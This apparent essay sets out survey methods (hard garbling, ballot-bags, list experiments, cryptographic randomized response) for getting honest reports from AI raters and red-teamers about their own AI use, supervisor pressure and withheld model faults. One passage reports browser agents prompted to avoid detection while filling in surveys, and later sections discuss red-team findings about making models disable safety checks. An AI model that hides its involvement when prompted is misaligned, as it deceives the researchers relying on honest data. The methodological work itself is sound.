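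The first conclusion is sound, but the second is doubtful. The estimates use only about seven workers per team, and the teams averaged 53. If 7.7% of a full team would report sexual harassment, that is about four people. So a victim who was the only one among the seven analyzed may well have had fellow victims in the rest of the team. Surveying so few people can also only understate how many teams have a victim, which makes it even less likely that a few supervisors were responsible.

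Whether a victim is alone matters for reporting escrows, which hold a complaint until someone else accuses the same person. An escrow would not help someone who was the only victim, but it could help victims who don't know about each other. In *Demand for Voice & Remedy Among Bangladeshi Garment Workers*, Boudreau, González-Torres and Chassang describe a trial of such an escrow among factories with a workers' helpline. The trial was still running when they wrote.

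### The follow-up

Boudreau and colleagues have since repeated the main result in a community survey of garment workers and in pilot surveys that drew on the same pool of people. In both, hard garbling significantly increased reports of threats, physical harassment and sexual harassment. This makes a chance finding unlikely, but it doesn't show that the complaints are true.

Boudreau and colleagues plan a larger trial that could provide more evidence. They aim to survey 5,377 workers, with a more even balance of men and women, at three to five factories that supply a large international clothing buyer. About a third of the workers would get direct questions, a third garbling at 20% and a third garbling at 1%. The trial should be able to detect much smaller effects than the first one found.

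The comparison between the two garbling rates is especially useful because the scripts differ only in the rate. Even after the researchers matched the other assurances, only the garbled script can include a promise that nobody except the interviewer will know about a "yes." The question about fatal accidents should also show whether garbling produces false reports. The plan does not include randomized response.

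The researchers planned to finish the main survey in February 2026. The registry entry by Boudreau and colleagues, last updated on January 4, 2026, lists the trial as "in development" with an end date of March 31, and contains no results.

### From garment workers to AI raters

The follow-up's business arrangement is closer to contracted rating than the first trial's. The buyer doesn't employ the workers, but it can get its suppliers to share staff lists and cooperate with outside researchers. A technology company could ask the same of the vendors that manage its raters. Like a clothing supplier, a vendor might fear losing its contract if the survey went badly, which is a good reason to keep individual records away from both companies.

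The questions about supervisors apply well to raters whose supervisors told them to approve unchecked answers. But none of the questions were about workers' own misconduct, so the trial offers no direct evidence that garbling would make raters more honest about letting an AI write their ratings.

The assumption that nobody complains falsely is also less plausible for raters, because a false report of unreasonable time limits brings none of the shame that a false report of sexual harassment could.

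Raters spend their days applying written guidelines, so they would probably find the explanation easier than the garment workers did, who averaged less than seven years of schooling. A web survey could garble the answers automatically, so no interviewer could enter the wrong code, but there would also be no interviewer to explain the method and notice confusion. Interviewers without the researchers' expertise can evidently run the phone version, since dRi, a Bangladeshi survey firm, says it used hard garbling in surveys about a harassment policy for the garment industry. Team estimates require stable teams and a list of their members, which may not exist for raters who pick up tasks on a crowd platform.

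Trust could be the hardest part of the trial to reproduce. The garment company's managers had asked for the survey, an established institute ran it, and everyone received strong promises of confidentiality. *Providing plausible deniability empowers workers to report harassment* (VoxDev, 2023) suggests that trust-building may matter more where workers get weaker assurances. Raters who have seen colleagues dismissed after a questionnaire are likely to need more trust-building than the garment workers did.

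Complaints in Bangladesh also had almost no consequences. Each one changed only a total that went to senior managers, so no supervisor faced an investigation that might have made him look for the person who complained. If a client audited a rating team after a complaint, the team's supervisor might look for that person, and the law may not remove this risk. The EU's AI Act extends whistleblower protection to people who report breaches of the act, but Richter and Kusner point out that such rules typically cover the confidentiality of the reporting channel, not what an audit reveals.

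## How honestly AI raters report on themselves

No published study appears to have tried randomized response, the crosswise model or hard garbling on people who label, moderate or red-team AI systems. The nearest work applies similar ideas in other settings. *Reconciling Privacy with Provenance for Language Model Watermarks* uses randomized response on the hidden marks that identify AI-written text, to estimate AI use across a group instead of detecting it in one person's writing. *Hidden Topics* (2026) runs list experiments on AI models, not on the people who rate them. Richter and Kusner offer theory and simulations but no trial.

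The evidence about raters is therefore indirect. Most of it concerns crowd workers. Researchers asked them openly whether they had used AI, then checked their answers against traces in their work.

### Denials on Prolific, admissions on Mechanical Turk

For *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) surveyed 250 US crowd workers in July and August 2025. They recruited 150 on Prolific, a platform used mainly by researchers, and 100 on Mechanical Turk. The survey had multiple-choice and written-answer questions about drones and privacy, and paid $1.25 for five minutes. Xu and Malkin told workers in the consent form that the page would record what they typed and where they clicked. In the last question, they asked whether workers had used AI to help fill out the survey, and promised that the answer would not affect their pay.

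The researchers built a detection rule from the browser records. It flagged anyone who had copied text out of the survey and pasted at least ten words of outside text into it. It also flagged anyone who had pasted at least once for every written question, which catches people who show the AI a screenshot instead of copying the text. One worker pasted text that included "Ask ChatGPT," the label of a pop-up in ChatGPT's interface, and deleted those words before submitting.

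None of the 150 Prolific workers admitted using AI. The rule flagged five of them: 4 of the 50 who took the standard survey, 1 of the 50 who took a longer version, and none of the 50 the researchers had asked to avoid AI. All five had denied it, although they knew about the recording and had been promised their pay.

Pay may not have been their main worry. Crowd workers need high approval ratings to get work, and this survey was open only to people with ratings above 98%. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) asked 155 researchers about their experience with crowd workers. Of the 44 who had noticed AI-written answers, 17 had rejected the submissions, 17 had blocked the workers and 7 had withheld payment. Only nine said workers had volunteered that they used AI.

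On Mechanical Turk, 19 of the 49 people who took the standard survey (38.8%) admitted using AI. The published detection rate for this group is 83.7%, or 41 people, but this counts everyone who either triggered the rule or admitted AI use. Since 17 of the 19 who admitted it had also triggered the rule, the browser records alone flagged 39 people, 22 of whom denied using AI.

Mechanical Turk workers may look more honest than Prolific workers only because many of them clicked without reading. Of the 39 whose records indicated AI use, 44% admitted using AI, compared with 2 of the 10 whose records did not, and chance could easily explain that difference. People answering at random would say "yes" half the time in both groups. Xu and Malkin suspect random clicking or scripts. About 41% of these Mechanical Turk workers had internet addresses closely related to someone else's, so some may have been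 working together. Across both platforms, only 67% of suspected AI users passed a simple reading check, compared with 91% of everyone else.

A second group of 51 Mechanical Turk workers took the survey with pasting disabled. This time 31.4% admitted using AI, and the researchers estimated from other signs that at least 27.5% had used it. But 29% gave useless answers, such as "traffic jam" to a question about data policy, and 14% left no keystroke records, perhaps because they had tampered with the page.

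The browser records can also be wrong. They miss a worker who retypes the AI's text, or who shows the AI screenshots and pastes only a few answers. They wrongly flag someone who drafts every answer in a word processor. Two researchers who read the responses judged that 11 of the flagged workers had written their own answers and that 6 of the unflagged ones had not.

The two measures also cover different things, so a mismatch between them isn't always a lie. The researchers counted any written answer composed with AI help, even if the AI only corrected the grammar. A worker who used AI only for grammar might sincerely say "no," while one who asked an AI to explain a question could truthfully say "yes" without meeting the researchers' definition.

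The Prolific result also shows that false denials can have little effect on the estimated share of AI users. If the records were right, direct questioning missed every AI user, but its estimate was only about 3 percentage points too low. With 150 people, Warner's design with a pack of cards would have had a standard error of about 7 points.

In February 2026, Xu and Malkin gave the survey to three AI agents that can operate a web browser. Gemini refused every time. Claude and Perplexity completed 63 surveys between them and disclosed in 61 of them that an AI had filled in the answers, including in some runs where the prompt told them to avoid detection. A rater who hands a questionnaire about AI use to an agent might therefore reveal the agent's use without knowing it. With randomized response, the agent would also have to roll the die, and the surveyor would learn nothing about whether the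 rater trusted the method.

### Estimates from 2023 and 2024

The older figures are now mainly of historical interest because the tools and the rules about using them have changed. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, had Mechanical Turk workers summarize research abstracts. They used keystrokes and a program trained to recognize AI-written text to estimate that 33% to 46% of the workers had used AI. A similar test on Prolific in July 2023 put the figure at about a third.

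The Prolific researchers then tested how a client's ban on AI affects workers' admissions of using it. In *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) randomly divided 720 workers into nine groups. Some received no instruction about AI, some a hint that the client wanted human writing, and some a direct request not to use AI. Within each condition, the researchers placed no technical restriction on a third of the workers, showed a third the text as an image, and disabled copying and pasting for the rest. Afterwards they asked everyone whether they had used ChatGPT for the task.

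The table compares admitted use with detected use in both projects. For the Mechanical Turk group that could paste, detected use comes only from the browser records.

| Workers | Date | Admitted AI use | Detected AI use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prolific, no instruction | July 2023 | 15.8% | 27.6% |
| Prolific, asked not to use AI | July 2023 | 3.0% | 24.0% |
| Prolific, standard survey | July–August 2025 | 0% | 8% |
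| Prolific, asked not to use AI | July–August 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| Mechanical Turk, standard survey | July–August 2025 | 38.8% | 80% |
| Mechanical Turk, pasting disabled | July–August 2025 | 31.4% | at least 27.5% |

Detected AI use on Prolific fell between 2023 and 2025, but the tasks differed, so the fall does not show that workers became less willing to use AI. The 2023 task was summarizing a medical abstract, which is tedious and which an AI does well, while the 2025 survey mostly asked for opinions.

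The first two rows suggest that the direct request reduced admissions of AI use by four-fifths, but detected use by only about an eighth. That would matter a lot for raters, whose contracts often forbid AI. But the contrast is much weaker across the whole experiment. Averaged over all three technical conditions, the request lowered admissions from 10.4% to 6.2% and detected use from 24.4% to 18.6%. Where the researchers had disabled pasting, admissions rose from 4.9% to 9.1%. Each group had only about 80 people, so the large difference in the first two rows may be partly luck.

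Of the 31 workers who left strong evidence of AI use, such as finishing impossibly fast or pasting in fragments of ChatGPT's interface, 11 admitted it. Another 31 workers said they had used ChatGPT, although they showed none of these signs and the text classifier had not flagged them. Some may have rewritten the output, and others may have misread the question.

The workers who left such obvious traces were careless. In the 2025 version of the article, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues report that self-declared AI users finished about 22% faster than other workers. They suggest that people who lightly edit an AI's text take longer and are less likely to admit using it. If so, the admission rate among all AI users could be lower than 11 in 31.

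Other surveys relied on self-reports alone. Christoforou, Demartini and Otterbacher (2024), in *Generative AI in Crowdwork for Web and Social Media Research*, surveyed workers on three platforms at two points in time. Mechanical Turk workers reported far more AI use than those on Prolific or Clickworker, and the answers did not change over time. Velutharambath and colleagues cite a 2025 survey by Zhang and others in which 34% of Prolific participants said they used AI for open-ended questions. That is hard to reconcile with none in 150, unless workers will admit to using AI in general but not on the task they are about to be paid for. In *Secret Use of Large Language Model (LLM)* (2024), 112 of 180 AI users said they had hidden their use from someone, but they were telling researchers, not the people they had deceived.

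### Indirect questions about AI use

The best evidence on whether indirect questions uncover more AI use comes from surveys of students. Two studies used list experiments, in which people report only how many statements on a list are true for them, not which ones.

Nguyen and Goto (2024), in *Unmasking academic cheating behavior in the artificial intelligence era*, surveyed 1,386 Vietnamese undergraduates in May 2023. The invitations came from the students' schools, which could fail a student for cheating and expel a repeat offender. Students given a list of four harmless statements counted 1.821 as true on average. Students whose list also included having cheated with ChatGPT counted 2.058. The difference implies that 23.7% had cheated. When the researchers asked the first group directly, 9.6% admitted it.

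The students were much more open about whether they planned to cheat in the future. Asked directly, 22.5% said they intended to cheat with ChatGPT, and the list experiment gave nearly the same figure, 21.6%. A likely reason is that a school can punish past cheating but can do little about a plan.

This second result also helps to rule out careless answers as an explanation. Someone who picks a total at random will average 2 on a list of four statements and 2.5 on a list of five, so random answerers look like a group in which half have cheated. About 35% of the students would have had to answer at random to raise 9.6% to 23.7%. The same carelessness should have raised the estimate for intentions to about 32%, but it did not, although a standard error of 7 points leaves some room for doubt. The subgroup results are much less reliable, since the differences that Nguyen and Goto report imply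 that about −10% of newly enrolled women had cheated.

Newton (2025), in *How vulnerable are UK universities to cheating with new GenAI tools?*, used a similar method in August 2024 with UK undergraduates recruited on Prolific. This seems to be the closest anyone has come to asking crowd workers indirectly about AI, though the question concerned their university work. When asked directly, 8.9% admitted cheating, while the list experiment implied that 21.9% had cheated. In both studies, the direct question found about 40% of the cheating that the list implied, which is close to the share of crowd workers who confessed (11 in 31). If 400 raters behaved the same way, about 16 of the 40 rule-breakers would admit to using AI, and the direct estimate would be 4%.

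However, Newton's gap has a standard error of roughly 6.5 points, and the wording may explain much of the gap. The direct question offered a third answer, that the student had used AI but did not know if it was cheating, and 9.4% chose it. The list had no such option. If all of those students would have counted the statement as true, the comparable direct figure is about 18%, and most of the gap disappears.

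Students disagreed about what counted as cheating. One who had ChatGPT write an essay plan denied having cheated, while another who asked it questions when stuck called that cheating. Raters whose managers tell them to consult Gemini face the same ambiguity, so a survey that asked whether they had "broken the rules on AI" would partly measure how they interpret the rules.

Newton's pilot also showed how easily people misread an unusual format. An attention check asked how many of six statements were true. Only the fifth was true, and many participants answered "5" instead of "1." Newton reworded the check and added an example before the main survey.

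Asking people about others is a simpler indirect method. For *Underreporting of AI use*, Yier Ling, Alex Kale and Alex Imas surveyed 338 students at the University of Chicago. About 60% said they used AI, but the students estimated that about 90% of their peers did. Students in a follow-up survey attributed the gap mostly to shame and the fear of seeming incompetent, according to the University of Chicago Department of Computer Science.

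Those explanations are plausible, but the 90% is not an estimate of true use. KQED's *Is Everyone Using AI?* points out that students may be overestimating their peers' use, underreporting their own, or both. It also describes the 90% differently, as the share who believed that the average student uses AI. If that was the question, the students could all have been honest. If 60% of students use AI, then the typical student uses it, and everyone could correctly say so. Raters asked about their colleagues could also be repeating rumors, especially where dismissals for AI use have made it a common topic.

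### What these studies leave out

All of this evidence concerns a single breach, mostly in written work. Many raters only choose the better of two answers or pick a label, which leaves no prose for a classifier to examine. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025) propose a check for such tasks in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*. The client has an AI label some of the same items. Among items to which the AI gave the same label, the client then tests whether a worker's answers match colleagues' answers more often on the same item than across two different items. A worker who contributes real judgment should score above zero, while one who copies the AI should score close to zero. The method works for workers who copy some or all of their labels, but the researchers' tests suggest that it would not reliably catch someone who forms an opinion first and then decides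 when to substitute the AI's. A careless worker who never used an AI could also get a low score.

The crowd workers in these studies were also strangers to the researchers, and they risked losing a small payment, having a submission rejected or having an account blocked. A contracted rater's employer knows her name and may be her only source of income. That should make her less willing to confess than a Prolific worker, but nobody has measured by how much. She also knows her colleagues and may care about the quality of a product she has worked on for years, which could make her more willing.

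None of the studies compared reports of pressure from a supervisor with a record of what the supervisor said. AWU-CWA and TechEquity asked data workers directly about their conditions and had nothing to check the answers against. Browser records would not verify reports of pressure, because they show that a rater pasted an answer but not that a supervisor told her to hurry.

None of this evidence covers red-teamers, so the denial rates from Prolific and the student surveys don't show how often red-teamers withhold flaws. A red-teamer who withholds a flaw conceals the result that the client paid for, not just how she did the task, as a crowd worker who hides AI use does. She may be the only person who has seen the flaw, and her boss may prefer that she keep it to herself.

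## Choosing and testing a method for raters and red-teamers

A client or vendor that wants honest reports from AI raters has to choose a method based on evidence from other groups, then test it. The methods differ in whom the respondent must trust and in what her employer would learn if the answers leaked.

### The options for a workforce of 400

An anonymous questionnaire with direct questions is the cheapest option. But a web form can store a login, an IP address or the time of each answer, and the rater can't check that it doesn't. *Unbiased and Accurate* (Crépon, Elsayed and Gazeaud, 2025) cites surveys in Nigeria in which people were less likely to give sensitive answers when analysts could still see individual responses. Direct questions are probably good enough for pay and hours, which raters already discuss with outsiders, but they are a poor choice for anything that could get a rater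 fired.

The ballot-bag lets respondents see that their answers are anonymous. Crépon and colleagues tested it in Egypt on 8,385 applicants to employment programs meant to reduce irregular migration. The sensitive question was whether they planned to go to Europe without official papers. An interviewer handed each respondent a sheet with no name on it. The respondent wrote the answer in private, folded the sheet, put it into a transparent bag and mixed it with the sheets already there. Interviewers told the first respondents that other people's sheets would soon join theirs.

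Everyone also answered the question directly and in a list experiment, at different points in the interview. Among men, 8.7% admitted such a plan when asked directly, compared with 13.2% on the ballots and 15.3% in the list experiment. Among women, the figures were 1.2%, 2.1% and 2.0%. The ballots were about as precise as direct questions, while the list experiment's standard errors were 3.4 times as large as the ballots' for men and 7.8 times for women. When the researchers evaluated the employment programs, the ballot data showed that the programs had reduced the share of men with migration plans by 5 percentage points, but the list experiment data showed no significant effect.

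Nobody knows who really planned to migrate, so the evidence for the ballots is that they gave higher figures and agreed with the list experiment. That agreement is weaker evidence for women, because the researchers estimate that only 23% of the women who reported a plan on the ballot also reported it in the list experiment, so the similar totals came mostly from different women. The survey team also lost some bags containing about 9% of the answers, although adjusting for this hardly changed the results.

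Nobody can connect a rater to her ballot, so a "yes" makes her manager no more suspicious of her than a "no" would. Even a weak dislike of lying could then be enough to make her answer truthfully. But the contractor who fears stricter auditing would still prefer a low total.

The bag does reveal the exact count. If all ten members of a team write "yes," the count exposes all of them, and if a supervisor has ordered the team to write "no," a single "yes" shows that someone disobeyed. A vendor should therefore use one bag for the whole workforce, and ballots with boxes to tick so that nobody can be identified by their handwriting. The ballot should also include very few personal details, since "woman, night shift, medical team" may describe one person. Raters who work from home would need a substitute, such as mailing unmarked ballots to an outside institute, but they would no longer see their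 ballots mixed in with the others.

List experiments are hard to recommend for this workforce because their estimates are imprecise. If the four harmless statements are unrelated and each is true for half the raters, a survey of 400 raters has a standard error of about 10 percentage points. Crépon and colleagues cite a study of irregular migration in four countries. It had more than 1,000 respondents in each country, but its 95% confidence intervals still typically spanned 20 percentage points.

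List experiments can also fail outright. Kotsadam and Løvgren (2025) gave two lists to more than 24,000 people in a Norwegian crime survey (*Is it Time to Put a Moratorium on List Experiments*). Adding a statement about domestic violence should raise the average count or leave it unchanged, but it significantly lowered the count on both lists. One possible explanation is "fleeing," in which people report a lower number to avoid any association with the subject. The researchers urge caution about using list experiments for domestic violence, even in large samples. *What Works for Measuring Intimate Partner Violence* describes three list experiments in Russia that also produced lower disclosure for the complex definitions of violence that the UN suggests.

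Raters could react the same way to a statement about AI use. If 10% of them have used AI but one rater in eight reports a count that is one too low, the estimate is −2.5%.

The table compares the methods for 400 raters with a prevalence of 10%, assuming everyone answers honestly. Hard garbling independently changes each "no" answer to "yes" with probability one-fifth.

| Method | Whom or what the rater must trust | What the employer learns from a leak | Standard error |
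|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous direct questions | Whoever runs the form | Who said "yes," if the form stored identities | 1.5 points |
| Ballot-bag | The unmarked paper and the mixing | The exact count, without names | 1.5 points |
| List experiment | The harmless statements, to keep her total from being the highest possible | Her total, which exposes her if every statement is true | About 10 points |
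| Randomized response with cards | Her own draw, and colleagues who follow the instructions | A "yes" that is 25% likely to come from a rule-breaker | 4.6 points |
| Hard garbling | The operator, to change answers as promised and discard the originals | A "yes" that is 36% likely to be real | 2.8 points |

The ballot-bag looks like the best choice for questions about raters' own conduct if the raters work in one place. Hard garbling seems better for questions about supervisors, because it records some complaints even if everyone obeys an order to say "no." It is also more practical for remote raters, provided an outside institute runs it and the raters helped choose that institute. Both recommendations rest on very few field trials, and no trial appears to have compared the two methods.

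### Who holds the die

If a vendor still wants to use randomized response, it has to decide who controls the device. *A Note on a Simple and Practical Randomized Response Framework* (Peeters, Lensvelt-Mulders and Lasthuizen, 2010) proposes an on-screen spinner for forced response. Unlike a physical spinner, it can't bend in the mail or stop on a line between two areas. But if the employer runs the page, it can log where the spinner stopped and identify which raters were instructed to answer truthfully. A "yes" from one of them is then a known admission.

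De Schrijver (2012), in *Sample Survey on Sensitive Topics*, tried to avoid this by putting the dice on a different website. The survey asked 272 people, most of them highly educated, about unethical behavior at work. They had to copy a link into another window, roll two dice there and return to the survey, which had no access to the result.

Most said they understood the instructions, but trust was weaker. On a scale from 1 to 6, agreement with "I do not trust this questioning method" averaged a little over 3. One participant would have preferred real dice, and another thought the survey might have saved his internet address. Some became suspicious because the dice told them to answer the sensitive question all three times, though that should happen to 42% of people with the odds De Schrijver used. The separate website would also protect a rater less on a work laptop, where her employer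 may be able to see every page she opens.

If a rater rolls a die at her own desk, the roll isn't logged, but nothing makes her follow the result. In *Polling with Physical Envelopes*, Moran and Naor propose polls that use envelopes or scratch-off cards instead of a computer and still let respondents deny their answers. But a rater who dislikes what a card shows might not hand it in.

### Enforcing the draw without revealing it

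Cryptography can make the respondent's software follow the set odds while hiding the draw from both sides. Ambainis, Jakobsson and Lipmaa describe several such protocols in *Cryptographic Randomized Response Techniques*. One can reproduce the odds of the pack of cards, 75% and 25%. It relies on digital commitments, which work like sealed envelopes. The rater can't change the contents after sealing them, and the surveyor can't read them.

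1. The rater's software prepares four envelopes in random order. If she broke the rule, three contain a 1 ("yes") and one contains a 0 ("no"). If she kept it, one contains a 1 and three contain a 0. A fifth envelope contains a 0 if she broke the rule and a 1 if she kept it.
2. The surveyor's software picks one of the first four and opens it by a procedure called oblivious transfer. The surveyor learns what is in that envelope and nothing about the others, and the rater doesn't learn which one it was.
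3. The rater's software supplies a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. It proves that every envelope contains a 0 or a 1, and that the sum of the first four plus twice the fifth is 3.
4. The surveyor's software checks the proof and stops if it fails.

The sum is 3 + 0 for a rule-breaker and 1 + 2 for anyone else, so the proof doesn't show which kind of rater she is. A rater who put "no" in all four envelopes would get a sum of 0 or 2, so the proof would fail.

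The rater must not see the result, because she could then quit whenever it looked bad. If half of the 90 rule-keepers who draw a "yes" close the browser before sending it, the surveyor receives 75 "yes" answers out of 355, and the estimate falls from 10% to about −8%. Ambainis and colleagues also offer a simpler version that lets the rater see the result, which a surveyor could use until too many people started quitting.

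The protocol can't stop a rater from refusing to take part or from telling her software that she kept the rule when she didn't. But it does limit how much dishonest answers can distort the estimate. If 20 of the 40 rule-breakers lie to the software, the estimate is 5%, as with direct questioning. If those 20 used the cards instead and always said "no", it would be 2.5%. The protocol also stops rule-keepers from lowering the estimate by withholding a "yes" that the device requires. Ambainis and colleagues leave lying and refusal to incentive design, since cryptography cannot prevent either.

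*Efficient Verifiable Differential Privacy with Input Authenticity* (2024) extends this kind of protocol to many other ways of scrambling data and adds protection against false inputs. The protection works for facts that someone has already certified, such as a person's age. Nobody certifies whether a rater has secretly used an AI, and a vendor with such a record wouldn't need the survey.

The same approach could produce the odds of hard garbling. With five envelopes, a rule-breaker's would all contain "yes," and a rule-keeper's would contain one "yes" and four "no." The operator would never receive the true answer, so raters would not have to trust the operator to discard it. They would still have to trust the software on their own device and whoever vouched for the mathematics. People often distrust even dice they understand, so a zero-knowledge proof probably would not reassure many raters.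 It might reassure a union's technical adviser, whose word the raters would probably trust more than the proof.

### Questions for each kind of secret

A good question describes an act rather than asking whether someone broke a rule, because raters may interpret the rules differently. It should also specify a time period and separate the rater's own choices from a supervisor's instructions. The following drafts are starting points for interviews with raters, who would know which words their projects use.

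| Sensitive fact | Draft question | Suggested method |
|---|---|---|
| Own breach | "In the past 30 days, have you submitted a rating or explanation that an AI tool produced, without being told to use one?" | Ballot-bag, or hard garbling for remote raters |
| Pressure | "In the past 30 days, has a supervisor told you to submit a rating without a check that the guidelines require?" | Hard garbling |
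| Withheld finding | "In the past six months, have you left a failure that you considered serious out of a red-team report?" | Hard garbling across many teams, plus a reporting channel |
| Unreported harm | "In the past 30 days, has material from this work caused you nightmares or unwanted thoughts that you have not told the company about?" | Ballot-bag or hard garbling, plus confidential support |

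A vendor may also want to know how often something happens. Peeters and colleagues adapt their spinner to six answers, from "never" to "more than 10 times." The spinner has a 3/4 chance of landing on an instruction to answer truthfully and a 1/24 chance of landing on each of the six forced answers. The estimated share in any category is the observed share minus 1/24, divided by 3/4. If 10% of 400 raters belong in the top category, the standard error is only about 2 percentage points, but a manager who sees a rater give that answer could raise the estimated chance that it is true from 10% to 68%. Few raters would find that reassuring, so a "yes" or "no" question is safer for asking about misconduct.

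### How many raters a trial needs

The most useful trial would randomly assign raters to direct questions or hard garbling and compare the reported rates. An outside institute should run both arms, with the same wording and confidentiality promises. It should assign raters only after they agree to take part, so that fear of one method doesn't affect who joins that arm.

Suppose direct questioning finds that 5% of raters report pressure, and the researchers want to be able to detect a rise to 10% under garbling. They choose a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of finding the difference if it exists. The required number in each arm is

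n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (V₁ + V₂) / (0.10 − 0.05)².

Here 1.96 and 0.84 are the values of the normal distribution for the significance level and the power. V₁ and V₂ are the variances that one respondent contributes in each arm. For direct questions,

V₁ = 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475.

With garbling at 0.2, a true reporting rate of 10% gives a recorded rate of 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.20 = 0.28. The estimator divides by 0.8, so the variance is

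V₂ = 0.28 × 0.72 / 0.8² = 0.315.

The trial therefore needs 7.84 × 0.3625 / 0.0025, or about 1,140 raters per arm. With Warner's method at p = 0.75, the "yes" rate would be 0.30, and V₂ would be 0.30 × 0.70 / 0.5² = 0.84. The trial would then need 7.84 × 0.8875 / 0.0025, or about 2,780 raters per arm.

The same calculation gives the sizes for other methods, each compared with direct questions.

| Method in the second arm | V₂ | Raters per arm |
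|---|---|---|
| Ballot-bag | 0.09 | 430 |
| Hard garbling, number of altered answers fixed in advance | 0.11 | 500 |
| Hard garbling, independent choices | 0.315 | 1,140 |
| Warner's method, p = 0.75 | 0.84 | 2,780 |
| List experiment, four harmless statements | 4.18 | 13,300 |

These are numbers of completed surveys. At the Bangladesh trial's 63% response rate, researchers using independent garbling would need to contact about 3,600 raters. A vendor the size of GlobalLogic in early 2025, with 1,800 raters, could expect about 570 completed surveys per arm. That is enough if the researchers fix the number of altered answers in advance, but far too few with independent garbling. The vendor with 400 raters could put at most 200 in each arm, and with independent garbling it could reliably detect only a rise from 5% to about 17.5% or more. It would do better to join a trial that a client runs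 across several vendors.

### Checks that a higher figure is a truer one

A doubling of reports could still come from confusion or false accusations, so the trial needs ways to tell these apart from honesty.

One test is a validation task in which the researchers know who broke a rule. They could pay raters to judge 20 AI answers, each with a link to a source, and require them to open every source before judging. The page would record which links each rater opens. Afterwards, the researchers would ask each rater, using the method assigned to that rater's arm, whether they had judged any answer without opening its source. The record of opened links is more reliable than the browser traces that researchers have used to detect AI use.

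The task should be tedious enough to tempt raters to skip sources. If 30% of the 1,140 raters in the garbled arm skip a source, that gives about 340 rule-breakers for measuring false negatives. If 60% of them admit it, the standard error of that 60% is about 3 percentage points. Among the 800 or so who opened every source, the false-positive rate has a standard error of just under 2 points. If only 10% skipped a source, the standard error for the rule-breakers' admission rate would rise to more than 5 points.

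The consent form should tell raters that the page records their activity, and the researchers should not share those records with the employer. Raters who realize that a lie can be checked may cheat less or confess more, as crowd workers seemed to when software recorded their dice rolls. Skipping a link in a research task is less serious than breaking a rule at work, so the task is a better test of whether the method confuses raters than of whether it overcomes their fear. The task also can't fully validate a ballot-bag, because the researchers could compare the ballot total with the recorded total but couldn't trace individual ballots without breaking the promise of anonymity.

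The researchers could also ask about something that hasn't happened to anyone. At a vendor with no fingerprint readers, they could ask, "Has your supervisor told you to sign in with a colleague's fingerprint?" A "yes" must come from a mistake, a random answer or a false accusation. Boudreau and colleagues plan to ask about fatal accidents in their follow-up for a similar purpose, and they expect garbling to make no difference to the results for that question. With 1,140 raters in the garbled arm, the trial would have about a three-in-four chance of detecting a 4% rate of false reports. If 4% of raters report the impossible instruction under garbling and nobody does under direct questioning, most of a five-point rise in reports of real pressure could also be false.

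The researchers should also use two garbling rates, such as the 1% and 20% in the planned Bangladesh trial, to see whether extra deniability brings more reports. To detect a difference between a reporting rate of 5% under low garbling and 10% under high garbling, each arm needs about 1,170 raters (3,500 across all three arms) if each answer is garbled independently, or about 500 (1,500 in total) if the researchers fix the number of altered answers. An arm that used randomized response would also need two sets of odds, but to estimate how many people always say "no."

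Boudreau and colleagues' script told workers that the system was "set up so that it's safe to report an issue" before it explained the garbling, so the reassurance alone could have encouraged some of them to report. A script for raters could begin with the mechanism: "If you answer yes, we record yes. If you answer no, there is a one-in-five chance that we record yes." Any general reassurance should be the same in both arms.

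### A red team of 30

None of these surveys works well for a single red team. Even hard garbling, which adds less noise than the cards, leaves a standard error of nearly 9 percentage points when all 30 members answer and three intend to report. A ballot-bag would give the exact count, but a boss who learned that three of his 30 red-teamers had withheld a serious flaw might guess who they were.

The client should instead have someone outside the team's chain of command interview all 30 red-teamers privately, for the same length of time, so that being seen in an interview doesn't mark anyone as a complainant. The interviewer can ask what happened and follow up on the answer, which a yes-or-no survey doesn't allow. She should tell the red-teamers beforehand what she would have to pass on and to whom.

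To measure withholding without asking anyone to confess, the client can also plant several known faults in a test version of the system and check which ones appear in the final report. A fault may be missing only because nobody found it, so the client also needs the attack logs, stored where the team's boss can't edit them. If the logs show that a red-teamer triggered a planted fault that the report omits, the client won't know whether the red-teamer or the boss left it out, but can ask about that specific event.

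A client or regulator that still wants a prevalence figure should pool results from many teams. With hard garbling, pooling ten teams of 30 would reduce the error to about 3 percentage points.

### When one person knows of a dangerous fault

Suppose the pooled survey finds that 10% of 300 red-teamers have withheld a serious failure. The client now knows that there may be about 30 such omissions, but not which systems they concern or whether any of those systems is already in use, so it can't use the result to repair anything.

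Adding noise to the reports themselves doesn't solve this. Chance can produce a "yes," but not a working set of instructions for making a model disable a safety check. Once engineers reproduce the fault, they know the report was real. The client could mix in invented reports, but the engineers would soon find out which were false, and checking them would delay work on the real ones.

Richter and Kusner limit how far one report may sway an auditor. With 20 systems and a limit of 10 percentage points, a report can raise a system's chance of being audited first only from 5% to 15%. That may be acceptable for a suspicion that can wait for later audits, but not for a fault that could hurt people next week. To act on such an urgent report almost every time, the client has to give up almost all of the deniability.

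Red-teamers therefore need a separate channel to someone who can stop a release and does not report to the boss who wanted a clean result. The channel should accept anonymous reports and allow follow-up questions, since engineers may need more details to reproduce a fault. The recipient can make the source harder to guess by adding the failing test to a routine batch, so that other testers find the fault again and the repair ticket cites their result. But if only one person could have known about the fault, that person has to rely on the recipient's discretion and on protection from retaliation.

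The survey can help the client judge whether people use the channel. If garbled answers suggest that 30 red-teamers have withheld serious failures but the channel has received only two reports, most of the 30 either don't know about it or don't trust it.
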